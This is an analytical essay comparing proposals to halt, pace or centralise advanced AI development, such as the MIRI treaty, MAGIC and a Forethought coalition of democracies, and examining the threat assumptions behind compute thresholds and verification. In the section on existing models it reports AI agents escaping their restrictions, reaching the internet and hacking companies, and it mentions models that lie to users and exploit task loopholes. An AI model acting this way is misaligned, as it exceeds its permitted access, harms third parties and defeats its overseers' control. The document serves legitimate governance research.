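# Threat assumptions behind proposals to halt, slow or contain advanced AI

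## What a proposal to stop dangerous AI has to assume

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and technologists have published plans to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing a catastrophe. Most of the plans concern superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which several leading companies say they want to build. Some plans would ban large training runs everywhere, while others would ban little and focus on better defences. Each plan depends on threat assumptions, which are beliefs that must be true for the plan to work or to be needed. These assumptions concern how much computing power a dangerous system needs, who can build one, what those people intend and how fast AI progresses.

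Five positions cover most of the published plans:

- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt advances in general AI capability and leave existing systems in use.
- Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would give one international project the sole right to build advanced AI.
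- The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, recommends pacing, in which the United States and China agree to slow development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.
- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance.
- Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, who discussed his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" with 80,000 Hours, argues for defensive acceleration (d/acc), which means speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power.

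The rules in a plan reveal its authors' beliefs about the threat, including unstated ones. People who would ban training runs above a certain size must think the danger lies above that size. People who would threaten to sabotage a rival's data centre must think they could find it and that damaging it would set the rival back. Exemptions also reveal beliefs, since a treaty that leaves today's models running makes sense only if those models cannot cause the catastrophe.

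Some authors state their assumptions, though fewer than one might hope. Hausenloy and colleagues write that their moratorium works only while computing power "remains a strong proxy for how advanced an AI model is". In *Plan A*, a follow-up to *AI 2040*, Larsen (2026) complains that rival plans stay abstract enough to fit many possible futures, which makes hidden difficulties and contradictions more likely. His group proposes "scenario scrutiny", which means writing a detailed and plausible story in which the plan succeeds. Such a story can still leave gaps. A reader who replied to the AI Futures Project's launch post objected that the scenario takes the politics for granted, since it seems to need political leaders who have adopted the AI safety community's view of a race to superintelligence by 2028.

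### Four questions about the threat

*How much compute does a dangerous system need?* Compute means computing power. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or cluster. A run's total is the number of chips multiplied by the speed each one achieves and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in a number format common in training. At half that speed, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 23,000 chip-days, which is a little over three weeks on 1,000 H100s or almost four years on 16. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert clusters into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

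A training threshold is the amount of computation, measured in FLOP, above which authorities monitor, license or ban a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals that set the threshold for a ban anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities.

Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability each year. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of a factor of three per year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and the 16 H100s that would need almost four years to reach it today could do so in six days. The factor of three is an average, and a single invention can reduce the requirement by much more. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind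 current language models, alone cut it about sevenfold.

A training threshold limits who can create a new AI system but does not restrict the use of systems that already exist. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and for a frontier model it occupies thousands of chips. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips per copy, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can do it. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping early partly because, once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm when run, governments would have to police inference as well, by more invasive means. The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear since OpenAI introduced its o-series models, because developers can now get better results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

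A proposal has to assume how many companies, governments and groups have the chips, money and skill to train a dangerous system. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough compute for the leading models of 2023. The number grows whenever the compute requirement falls. It can also grow overnight if a model's weights leak, because copying the file costs almost nothing compared with producing it.

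A proposal to stop dangerous AI has to assume whether the danger comes from careless developers, malicious users or rival states. Even well-meaning developers can build a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals they did not intend, so a proposal aimed mainly at preventing misalignment has to restrain everyone able to build the system. A proposal aimed mainly at preventing misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, can leave responsible developers alone and concentrate on keeping their models away from malicious users. A rival state might build a system that does exactly what it is told and use it to dominate its neighbours, or might start a war to prevent someone else from doing so. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterring states with the threat of sabotage and keeping chips, research secrets and model weights out of the hands of rogue actors. Intent is harder to measure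 than compute, but one can at least ask who would break a given rule if they could, and with what resources.

A proposal has to assume how much time will pass between evidence strong enough to move governments and the point when nothing they do can help. A plan that begins with negotiations after a scare needs that interval to last years. AI R&D automation, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces their successors, could shorten it. Scher and colleagues think such automation could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Once an agreement is in force, a proposal also has to assume how long a country that abandons it would need to build the forbidden system, which is often called breakout time.

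### Two tests for an unstated assumption

The sufficiency test identifies what must be true for a plan to prevent the harm if governments adopt it as written. The necessity test identifies what must be true for no milder plan to prevent the harm. Both are tests of fact, so a plan can pass them and still require greater sacrifices than people are willing to make.

A worldwide ban on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to prevent harm only if a dangerous system needs more compute than that, and goes on needing more for as long as the ban lasts. If the smallest dangerous run takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, the ban has a hundredfold margin. Algorithmic progress has historically cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, and at that rate the margin would last a little over four years. A tenfold margin would last about two. Lowering the threshold every year would preserve the margin, but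 inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters. The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress itself, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. Supporters of a limit on training runs alone must assume either that progress will slow by itself or that they need only a few years.

The ban must also reach everyone who could break it. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement has to be under control. So there can't be much hidden compute, meaning AI chips outside any monitoring regime. Violations also have to be found early enough for somebody to stop them. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes roughly seven to eight months on 100,000 H100s, again at half their top speed, and about 23 days on a million. Within that period other governments have to notice the run, agree on what it is, and persuade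 or force its owner to shut it down. The ban therefore depends on the intentions of states as much as on chips. Every state with enough chips must prefer to comply, or other states must be willing to compel it.

The rule also depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that no dangerous model exists yet, which matters because the ban does not restrict inference. The second is that nobody can make a permitted model dangerous, whether by training it further in small instalments or by running it for longer. The ban would not stop a terrorist who can do enough damage with a model below the threshold.

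A ban is necessary only if milder measures would fail. Governments could instead license training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, but licensing falls short if even a careful developer cannot make the system safe, or if an inspector cannot tell whether the developer has succeeded. Supporters of a ban therefore tend to believe that misalignment is a hard technical problem. If misuse were the only danger, a licence with strict conditions on access and security might be enough. Governments could also let developers train any system and test it before release. Hausenloy and colleagues reject this because a system might improve rapidly during training and become dangerous before anyone tests it.

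Another alternative is for governments to prepare a ban and impose it when the danger becomes clear. That fails if the warning comes too late or never comes, and Scher and colleagues argue that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. They add that chips will spread in the meantime and become harder to track. Finally, society could build defences and adapt, as it does with most technologies. This fails only if at least one catastrophic use of AI stays cheaper to carry out than to defend against, or gives attackers a long enough head start. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that such a use exists and offer biological weapons as a possible example. Supporters of d/acc would dispute this, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about that assumption.

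The argument that a ban is necessary can conflict with the argument that it is sufficient. If a dangerous system turns out to be cheap to train, licensing and defence both look weaker, which strengthens the case that a ban is necessary. But cheap training also puts the system within reach of actors that no inspector could find, so the ban is less likely to be sufficient. A supporter therefore has to believe that dangerous AI is expensive enough to train that inspectors can catch it, and too dangerous for milder measures. Scher and colleagues take roughly this view when they call their treaty technically sufficient if implemented today and warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

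### Why nuclear nonproliferation is the usual model

Writers on AI governance often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The comparison appeals partly because of the scale of the harm and partly because the institutions already exist. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks by accounting for nuclear material and inspecting facilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. A proposal that borrows this model also assumes three features of the nuclear case: a scarce material, a small number of states able to use it, and facilities too large to hide. For AI,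 chips take the place of uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training to uranium enrichment and illustrates the point with a photograph of a 960-megawatt data-centre campus beside a nuclear power station, both easy to see. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws the same comparison but notes that it is inexact, because chips do the processing and are not the material being processed. On that reading, they are closer to centrifuges.

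Each of the three features is a threat assumption, and each holds less well for AI. Chips are scarce because few firms can make them, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they give off no radiation for a border guard to detect. Model weights are digital files that people can copy without limit. Private companies lead the work more than states do. Governments lack the shared sense of danger that followed Hiroshima, and Hatz cites an argument that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The biggest difference may be algorithmic progress. If the historical trend continues, chip inspectors would have to look for a cluster one third the size every year, while nuclear inspectors can look for much the same quantity of material decade after decade.

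## A treaty that halts progress towards superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published the agreement by Scher and colleagues, a draft treaty of fifteen articles with notes on the reasons and precedents for each. The draft is based on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published two months earlier, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. A shorter treaty from 2023 already contained the draft's central idea, a worldwide ban on training above a fixed amount of compute.

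### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that states ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments, outside audits and information security rules. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they required. Miotti expected better algorithms to reduce the compute needed to build dangerous systems, so governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper threshold.

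The treaty leaves most of the enforcement for later. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate an international agency to check them. The text does not explain how that agency would find undeclared chips, and it puts no limit on research. But it is stricter than the MIRI agreement on existing models. Its ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would have applied to GPT-4, which took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to an estimate in MIRI's *Summary* of its own proposal. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) still favours prohibition and urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

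### How the MIRI agreement would work

The agreement begins with the United States and China because they lead in AI and have the influence to bring other countries in. The two governments form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each can veto the decisions of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff track chips, review research and adjust thresholds. If delay would create a security risk, the head of that body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Neither government has to trust the other, since each does its own verification and receives everything the technical body learns. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

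New training runs may not exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, and to any training of a model that predates the agreement. Runs between 10²² FLOP and these limits need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The developer must submit all code and data beforehand and may use only techniques on an approved list. Regulators can make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

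| Training compute | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²¹ FLOP | No special rules | No approval needed |
| 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP | Safeguards required | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Safeguards required | Approval and monitoring; ban on post-training above 10²³ |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on development, possession and use | Ban on new training; existing models stay in use |

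The upper limit on training compute is below what leading models used in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. They would prefer to regulate models by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training.

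To keep anyone from secretly doing a forbidden training run, the agreement limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. With a number format that doubles their usual speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Very few individuals own that many. Governments have 120 days to find every larger cluster, using sales records, electricity data, inspections and informants, and move it into a declared facility. Owners keep their chips and can still use them remotely.

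According to the proposal, finding old chips still matters even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world total. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, and the Council could cap yearly production so that no country builds up a stockpile and then leaves the treaty.

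Inspectors at declared facilities have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. They can install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner described it correctly. They can also require slow network connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs far more bandwidth than inference. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off.

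The research restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They also cover better AI chips and training methods that would let someone escape monitoring. The technical body sorts such research into a controlled category, which it monitors, and a banned category, which governments may not fund, host, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, continues.

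Members do not supply AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stay outside the agreement. If one of those countries tries to build superintelligence, members can escalate from sanctions and visa bans to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. The attacking government has to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and other members promise not to retaliate. A country that leaves the agreement must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it still faces attack if it starts a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents: Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

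A harsher treaty would destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them. A country that broke it might then need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas under the MIRI draft it could start with the chips it already has. The MIRI draft rejects that option so that people can keep the benefits of current AI. This choice assumes that inspectors would notice a violation quickly and that governments would act on it.

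### Why the authors think a milder treaty would fail

India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, but the treaty probably still keeps the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise be. Scher and colleagues do not think a treaty on superintelligence could survive even one such failure. They compare the danger of a single superintelligence built by any country outside the agreement to that of a mass exchange of nuclear weapons. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that a pause by both the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that not every country has to sign, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect projects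 in other countries.

Compliance depends on whether political leaders share this view of the danger. A government that expects any superintelligence to escape control has little reason to cheat, but one that thinks it could control a superintelligence may see a secret project as a route to dominance. The authors accept that an aligned superintelligence might give its owner unrivalled economic and military power. They say that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change once leaders understand the risk, but the treaty's design cannot guarantee that it will.

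Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since governments already demand strict precautions in nuclear power against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or who thinks a less drastic measure would remove most of the risk, can reject the treaty without disputing that it would work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers other paths, including light regulation, mutual sabotage and one country's bid for control over global AI development, and judges them all unacceptably risky.

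The authors want a halt that can last for decades because they think misalignment is probably very hard to prevent. An automated process sets a model's billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can give the model a particular goal by adjusting them by hand. Developers have not solved easier problems either, such as stopping current models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. The authors accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they think it might also end too soon.

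Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this will work because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to rely on. If they are wrong, a much shorter halt would be enough. The agreement they propose has no expiry date, and Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is unclear which conditions should end such limits.

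The longer the halt has to last, the more it depends on restricting research. If algorithms kept improving at their historical rate, twenty years of research would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of more than three billion. Limits on data centres would eventually stop working, because ordinary home computers would be enough. An approach other than deep learning, the method behind current models, might need far less compute from the start. There is some reason to think large savings are possible, since today's models need much more data than a person does to learn. The proposal describes restricting research as normally a bad idea, but presents it as the only apparent way to make the chip limits last.

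### Checking a ban on research

Research leaves less physical evidence than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. The MIRI agreement lets anyone own twice that capacity without monitoring, so its chip rules alone would miss much of the research that matters. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to run larger tests, which are easier to detect.

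Inspectors can also watch people. In the 2025 agreement, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical to frontier development. Around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher thinks inspectors would plausibly need to watch thousands or tens of thousands of people. Many of them would stop once the work became a crime, and investors would withdraw too. He guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even that much effort could make real progress during a halt lasting decades.

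Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, grouped by what they are meant to catch. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective at finding secret projects. Governments could offer asylum to informants and their families and, like the US Securities and Exchange Commission, pay informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. Inspectors could also interview researchers, search premises under international warrants and run sting operations. Some of the methods are unproven. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no country has ever used that right, and polygraph tests remain unproven for screening people.

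Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to declare themselves to inspectors. They could keep offering existing models but not do research to improve them. Inspectors could work inside these companies full-time, as they do at American nuclear power plants. AI systems could screen the companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. The screening works only if nobody can trick it and inspectors can confirm that it checks everything.

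Inspectors could also review training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar techniques. A secret team that discovered a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster would risk exposure if it then used the algorithm on a large monitored one. This is among the more convincing of the 28 mechanisms, because a violator who needs a lot of compute has to use monitored chips. It fails if the new algorithm saves so much compute that the hidden cluster is enough.

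Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest unsolved problem, and automating AI research makes them more dangerous. As long as research needs human experts, a violator has to recruit from a small group that inspectors can watch. Once AI systems can do the research, the violator needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher expects that AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

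Governments could respond by scanning what people ask models to do, or by allowing chips to run only approved models. Inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to cover almost every relevant cluster. Users might also disguise forbidden work. The closest precedent for restricting chips to approved models is copy protection for digital media, which has a poor record. Automation helps inspectors in one respect because intrusive monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections when its targets are AI systems rather than people. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify restrictions on research.

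### Whether existing models are safe to run

Automated research also threatens the assumption that lets the MIRI agreement leave today's models in use. Controlling training is enough only while no finished model is dangerous to run. A model could become dangerous to run by enabling a catastrophe directly, for instance through cyberattacks, or by doing enough AI research to make up for the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues wrote in their notes that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much through inference. They published the plan in November 2025 and called it technically sufficient "if implemented today".

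Models have become considerably more capable since then. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that by March 2026 Anthropic had found hacking ability at the level of a nation state in its Mythos model. In April the company announced Project Glasswing to try to head off a cybersecurity crisis. By their account, AI agents at OpenAI began to break out of their restrictions in May, reached the internet and started hacking other companies in July. The three writers campaign for a halt, and these incidents fell far short of a catastrophe. But Mythos is a clear test of the condition, because anyone who has the model can use its hacking ability just by running it. The MIRI agreement would let its owner keep running it and, with approval, train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP.

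The condition looks weaker still for AI research. Scher, the agreement's lead author, wrote in June 2026 that humans remained important to this research, but that the balance would probably shift substantially towards AI systems within several years. He thus expects AI systems to do much of the research before any government adopts the agreement. His team's judgement of August 2025 is out of date. Calling a limit on training sufficient now requires first assessing the models already in use.

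The draft treaty might already cover AI research done by models. Owners must switch off their chips when inspectors cannot rule out prohibited activity, and its research ban presumably applies whether a person or a model does the work. If models became good enough at AI research, governments would have to monitor what people use them for or shut down a large share of the world's AI chips. Either step would weaken one of the main incentives to join, which is that members can keep using AI under supervision. Models with public weights are harder to control. Scher and colleagues admit that governments cannot stop people from using weights that developers have already released, and clusters of up to 16 H100s would remain unmonitored. A ban on possession and use, like the one in the 2023 treaty, would not make these copies easier to find.

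MIRI does not appear to have revised the agreement. Its May 2026 summary kept the same thresholds and articles and did not discuss whether the models of 2026 are safe to run. The abstract of the conference version by Scher and colleagues, from July 2026, still includes the words "if implemented today". As of early September 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog listed no new draft, but it did list work on several of the agreement's weak points. A post from December 2025 argues that the compute needed to match an existing capability may fall by a factor of 60 per year, far faster than the agreement assumes. A project from August 2026 examines how heavier use of inference compute affects training thresholds. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses the possibility that a violator could spread one training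 run across many places.

Gradual adoption would make the condition harder to meet. MIRI suggests that the United States and China might start by jointly promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then share information about their most powerful systems, and only later negotiate limits on training. Developers could keep training more capable models in the meantime. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, advises against smaller first steps because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". A halt that followed several years of such steps would probably need controls on inference from the start.

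## One multinational project as the only permitted developer

Scher and colleagues say governments might lift their halt once certain conditions hold, including the creation of a globally monitored AI project that works with due caution. Hausenloy and colleagues would set up such a project at the start. Their 2023 proposal would create the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) and ban advanced AI development everywhere else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. In 2026 the research organisation Forethought published another design, in which the United States and its allies would build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

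Both plans need a central team that can build advanced AI safely, and both treat racing between developers as a main source of danger. They also need ways to restrict developers outside the project and prevent theft of its model weights.

### How MAGIC would work

Members of MAGIC would ban training runs above a fixed size outside the project. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same upper limit as in the MIRI agreement. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues say these companies already track the size of training runs, so domestic enforcement would need no new monitoring. In the longer term, members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not comply. Narrow AI, such as systems for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue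 as before.

The consortium's researchers would first try to build "provably safe" equivalents of models about as capable as GPT-4. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more capable, and if they failed, they would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a global compute cap so that no competitor can overtake the consortium while it waits.

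The first products would be scientific results, such as the protein structures that the AI system AlphaFold predicts. Such results cost almost nothing to copy, so every member could have them. General-purpose systems would come later, if the researchers judged them safe enough, and members would share the profits. The United States and China could lead the consortium, but every country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. They would therefore let many countries join the moratorium but let only a few people work on the most sensitive research.

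Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to their proposal. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoria and build a treaty on them. They also give no voting rules, which is a serious gap because somebody has to decide when a model is safe enough to improve.

### Forethought's coalition of democracies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific about control. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, calls his design "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

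The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders to pass one.

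The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, so that the project can get far enough ahead of its competitors to slow down at dangerous moments. Half of its computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. He concedes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, that the United States might refuse the kill switches, in which case each founding country could own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

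MacAskill compares his design with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| US government project | Limits the power of any one country; more legitimate; likelier to share benefits; possibly a larger lead | More bureaucratic; secrets may be harder to keep |
| Private companies under regulation | Less racing; possibly better security | More room for abuse of power; less innovation |
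| UN-led project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate; less likely to include China |

He tentatively prefers the international project to all three, but has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that automated AI research will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If both are true, regulated companies look better than they do in his comparison. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), develops a version of that alternative, in which companies would build AGI within a framework set by government and people around the world would be encouraged to buy shares in them.

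### China's place and the extent of the monopoly

The two designs differ most over China. Hausenloy and colleagues name it as a possible leader alongside the United States. MacAskill would invite China to join but not as a founder, because he presumes the United States would refuse. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. China could buy part of the 23% of equity set aside for later members, and would then be helping to pay for a project under American control.

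Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains the preference for democracies. If AI progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI could gain enough of an advantage to become a de facto world government, and a coalition of democracies seems less likely than a single state to turn into a dictatorship. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a similar allied project under American leadership. It would start with a pilot, then gradually increase investment, absorb the remaining projects and finally make agreements with adversaries.

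The designs also differ in how much the monopoly covers. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train any model above the threshold. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, other developers in member countries could freely train models of up to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MAGIC threshold. They could exceed that with permission if inspectors verified that the model would be unable to meaningfully automate AI R&D.

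In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues that automated AI research is the most worrying capability because it could turn controllable systems into superintelligence very quickly. A monopoly would therefore need to cover only large training runs aimed at automating AI research or at other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could keep improving AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiation, which might help governments cope with rapid change. Very few companies can afford training runs of this size, so the project could audit models during training and place supervisors inside the companies.

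It may be hard to separate the forbidden ability from permitted ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, and a model that writes good software can presumably write AI software too. MacAskill replies that laws against fraud work without an exact definition of fraud. But courts can punish fraud after it happens, whereas a model that can automate AI research may do irreversible harm before anyone goes to court. MacAskill also acknowledges that outsiders might be able to turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with further training. MAGIC's broader ban avoids some of these judgements, but it would also stop useful large models.

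### Whether a careful team could succeed

Supporters of a halt object that no team, however careful or international, knows how to build superintelligence safely. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such a project to a collaboration of alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold by working together.

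As a partial answer, Hausenloy and colleagues argue that human-level intelligence does not have to be fatal, because people are intelligent and have not caused human extinction. They mention cognitive emulation, an approach that tries to build systems with predictable limits by imitating human-like reasoning, but admit that there is little empirical evidence for such safer designs. The human example is also weak support for the project, because it gives engineers no method for building such a system and no evidence about systems far more capable than people.

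The risk that MAGIC's directors would break its rules is a more serious problem than the alchemist argument. If nobody can prove a model safe, those rules require the consortium to stop, which would make MAGIC a halt with a research institute attached. But MAGIC has no stated procedure for deciding what counts as proof, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the directors would obey, though they concede that they know less about institutions than about AI. They expect the institute's scientists to promise wealth and a cure for cancer, and its leaders might have to reject thousands of proposals over several decades. They point out that the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with their fatal test after three earlier attempts, and that NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays in quick succession.

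In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests ways to make it easier to refuse to proceed. She considers a project run by the US government but doesn't argue that one should exist. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block the training of new models. At fixed checkpoints, developers would have to make a positive case for safety before continuing, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause or dissent through a representative who protects their anonymity. These rules would require the people who want to proceed to justify doing so, but a board under enough political pressure could still approve a dangerous model.

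MacAskill's design would let the project build superintelligence without proof that it is safe. The members would agree on a responsible scaling policy, meaning a set of safety conditions for further development. MacAskill expects AI systems to do much of the safety research once they are about as capable as human researchers, and wants the project to have time to use them. Even if these systems were imperfectly aligned, he thinks people could control them or pay them. Scher and colleagues think early AGI systems are unlikely to be either aligned or controllable, and doubt that developers could be justifiably confident of either. On this point MacAskill's plan is riskier than MAGIC, because it would continue development where MAGIC would stop.

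*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* reaches a similar conclusion about a national project led by the United States. Barnett and Scher rate its risk of misuse as low, because one developer can apply safeguards and limit the spread of dangerous models, but the risk of losing control of the AI as high. Supporters of a halt do not reject a central project forever. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, and suggest enhancing the intelligence of adults first. Finke points out that a global project would reduce the risks only indirectly, by letting its members spend more on preparation.

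### Whether racing is the main danger

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China could end badly in three ways. The other side could win, the rivalry could cause a war, or developers could neglect safety and lose control of their systems. The race makes war more likely partly because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so each side might overestimate its chances. A single project that included both countries would address all three dangers. But ending the race prevents a loss of control only if, with more time, developers would know how to build the system safely.

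A project that left China out could make the race worse. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that China might respond by centralising its own AI development, trying harder to steal model weights or blockading Taiwan. Pausing would also be politically harder for a project founded to beat China. Competition also has some benefits, since companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

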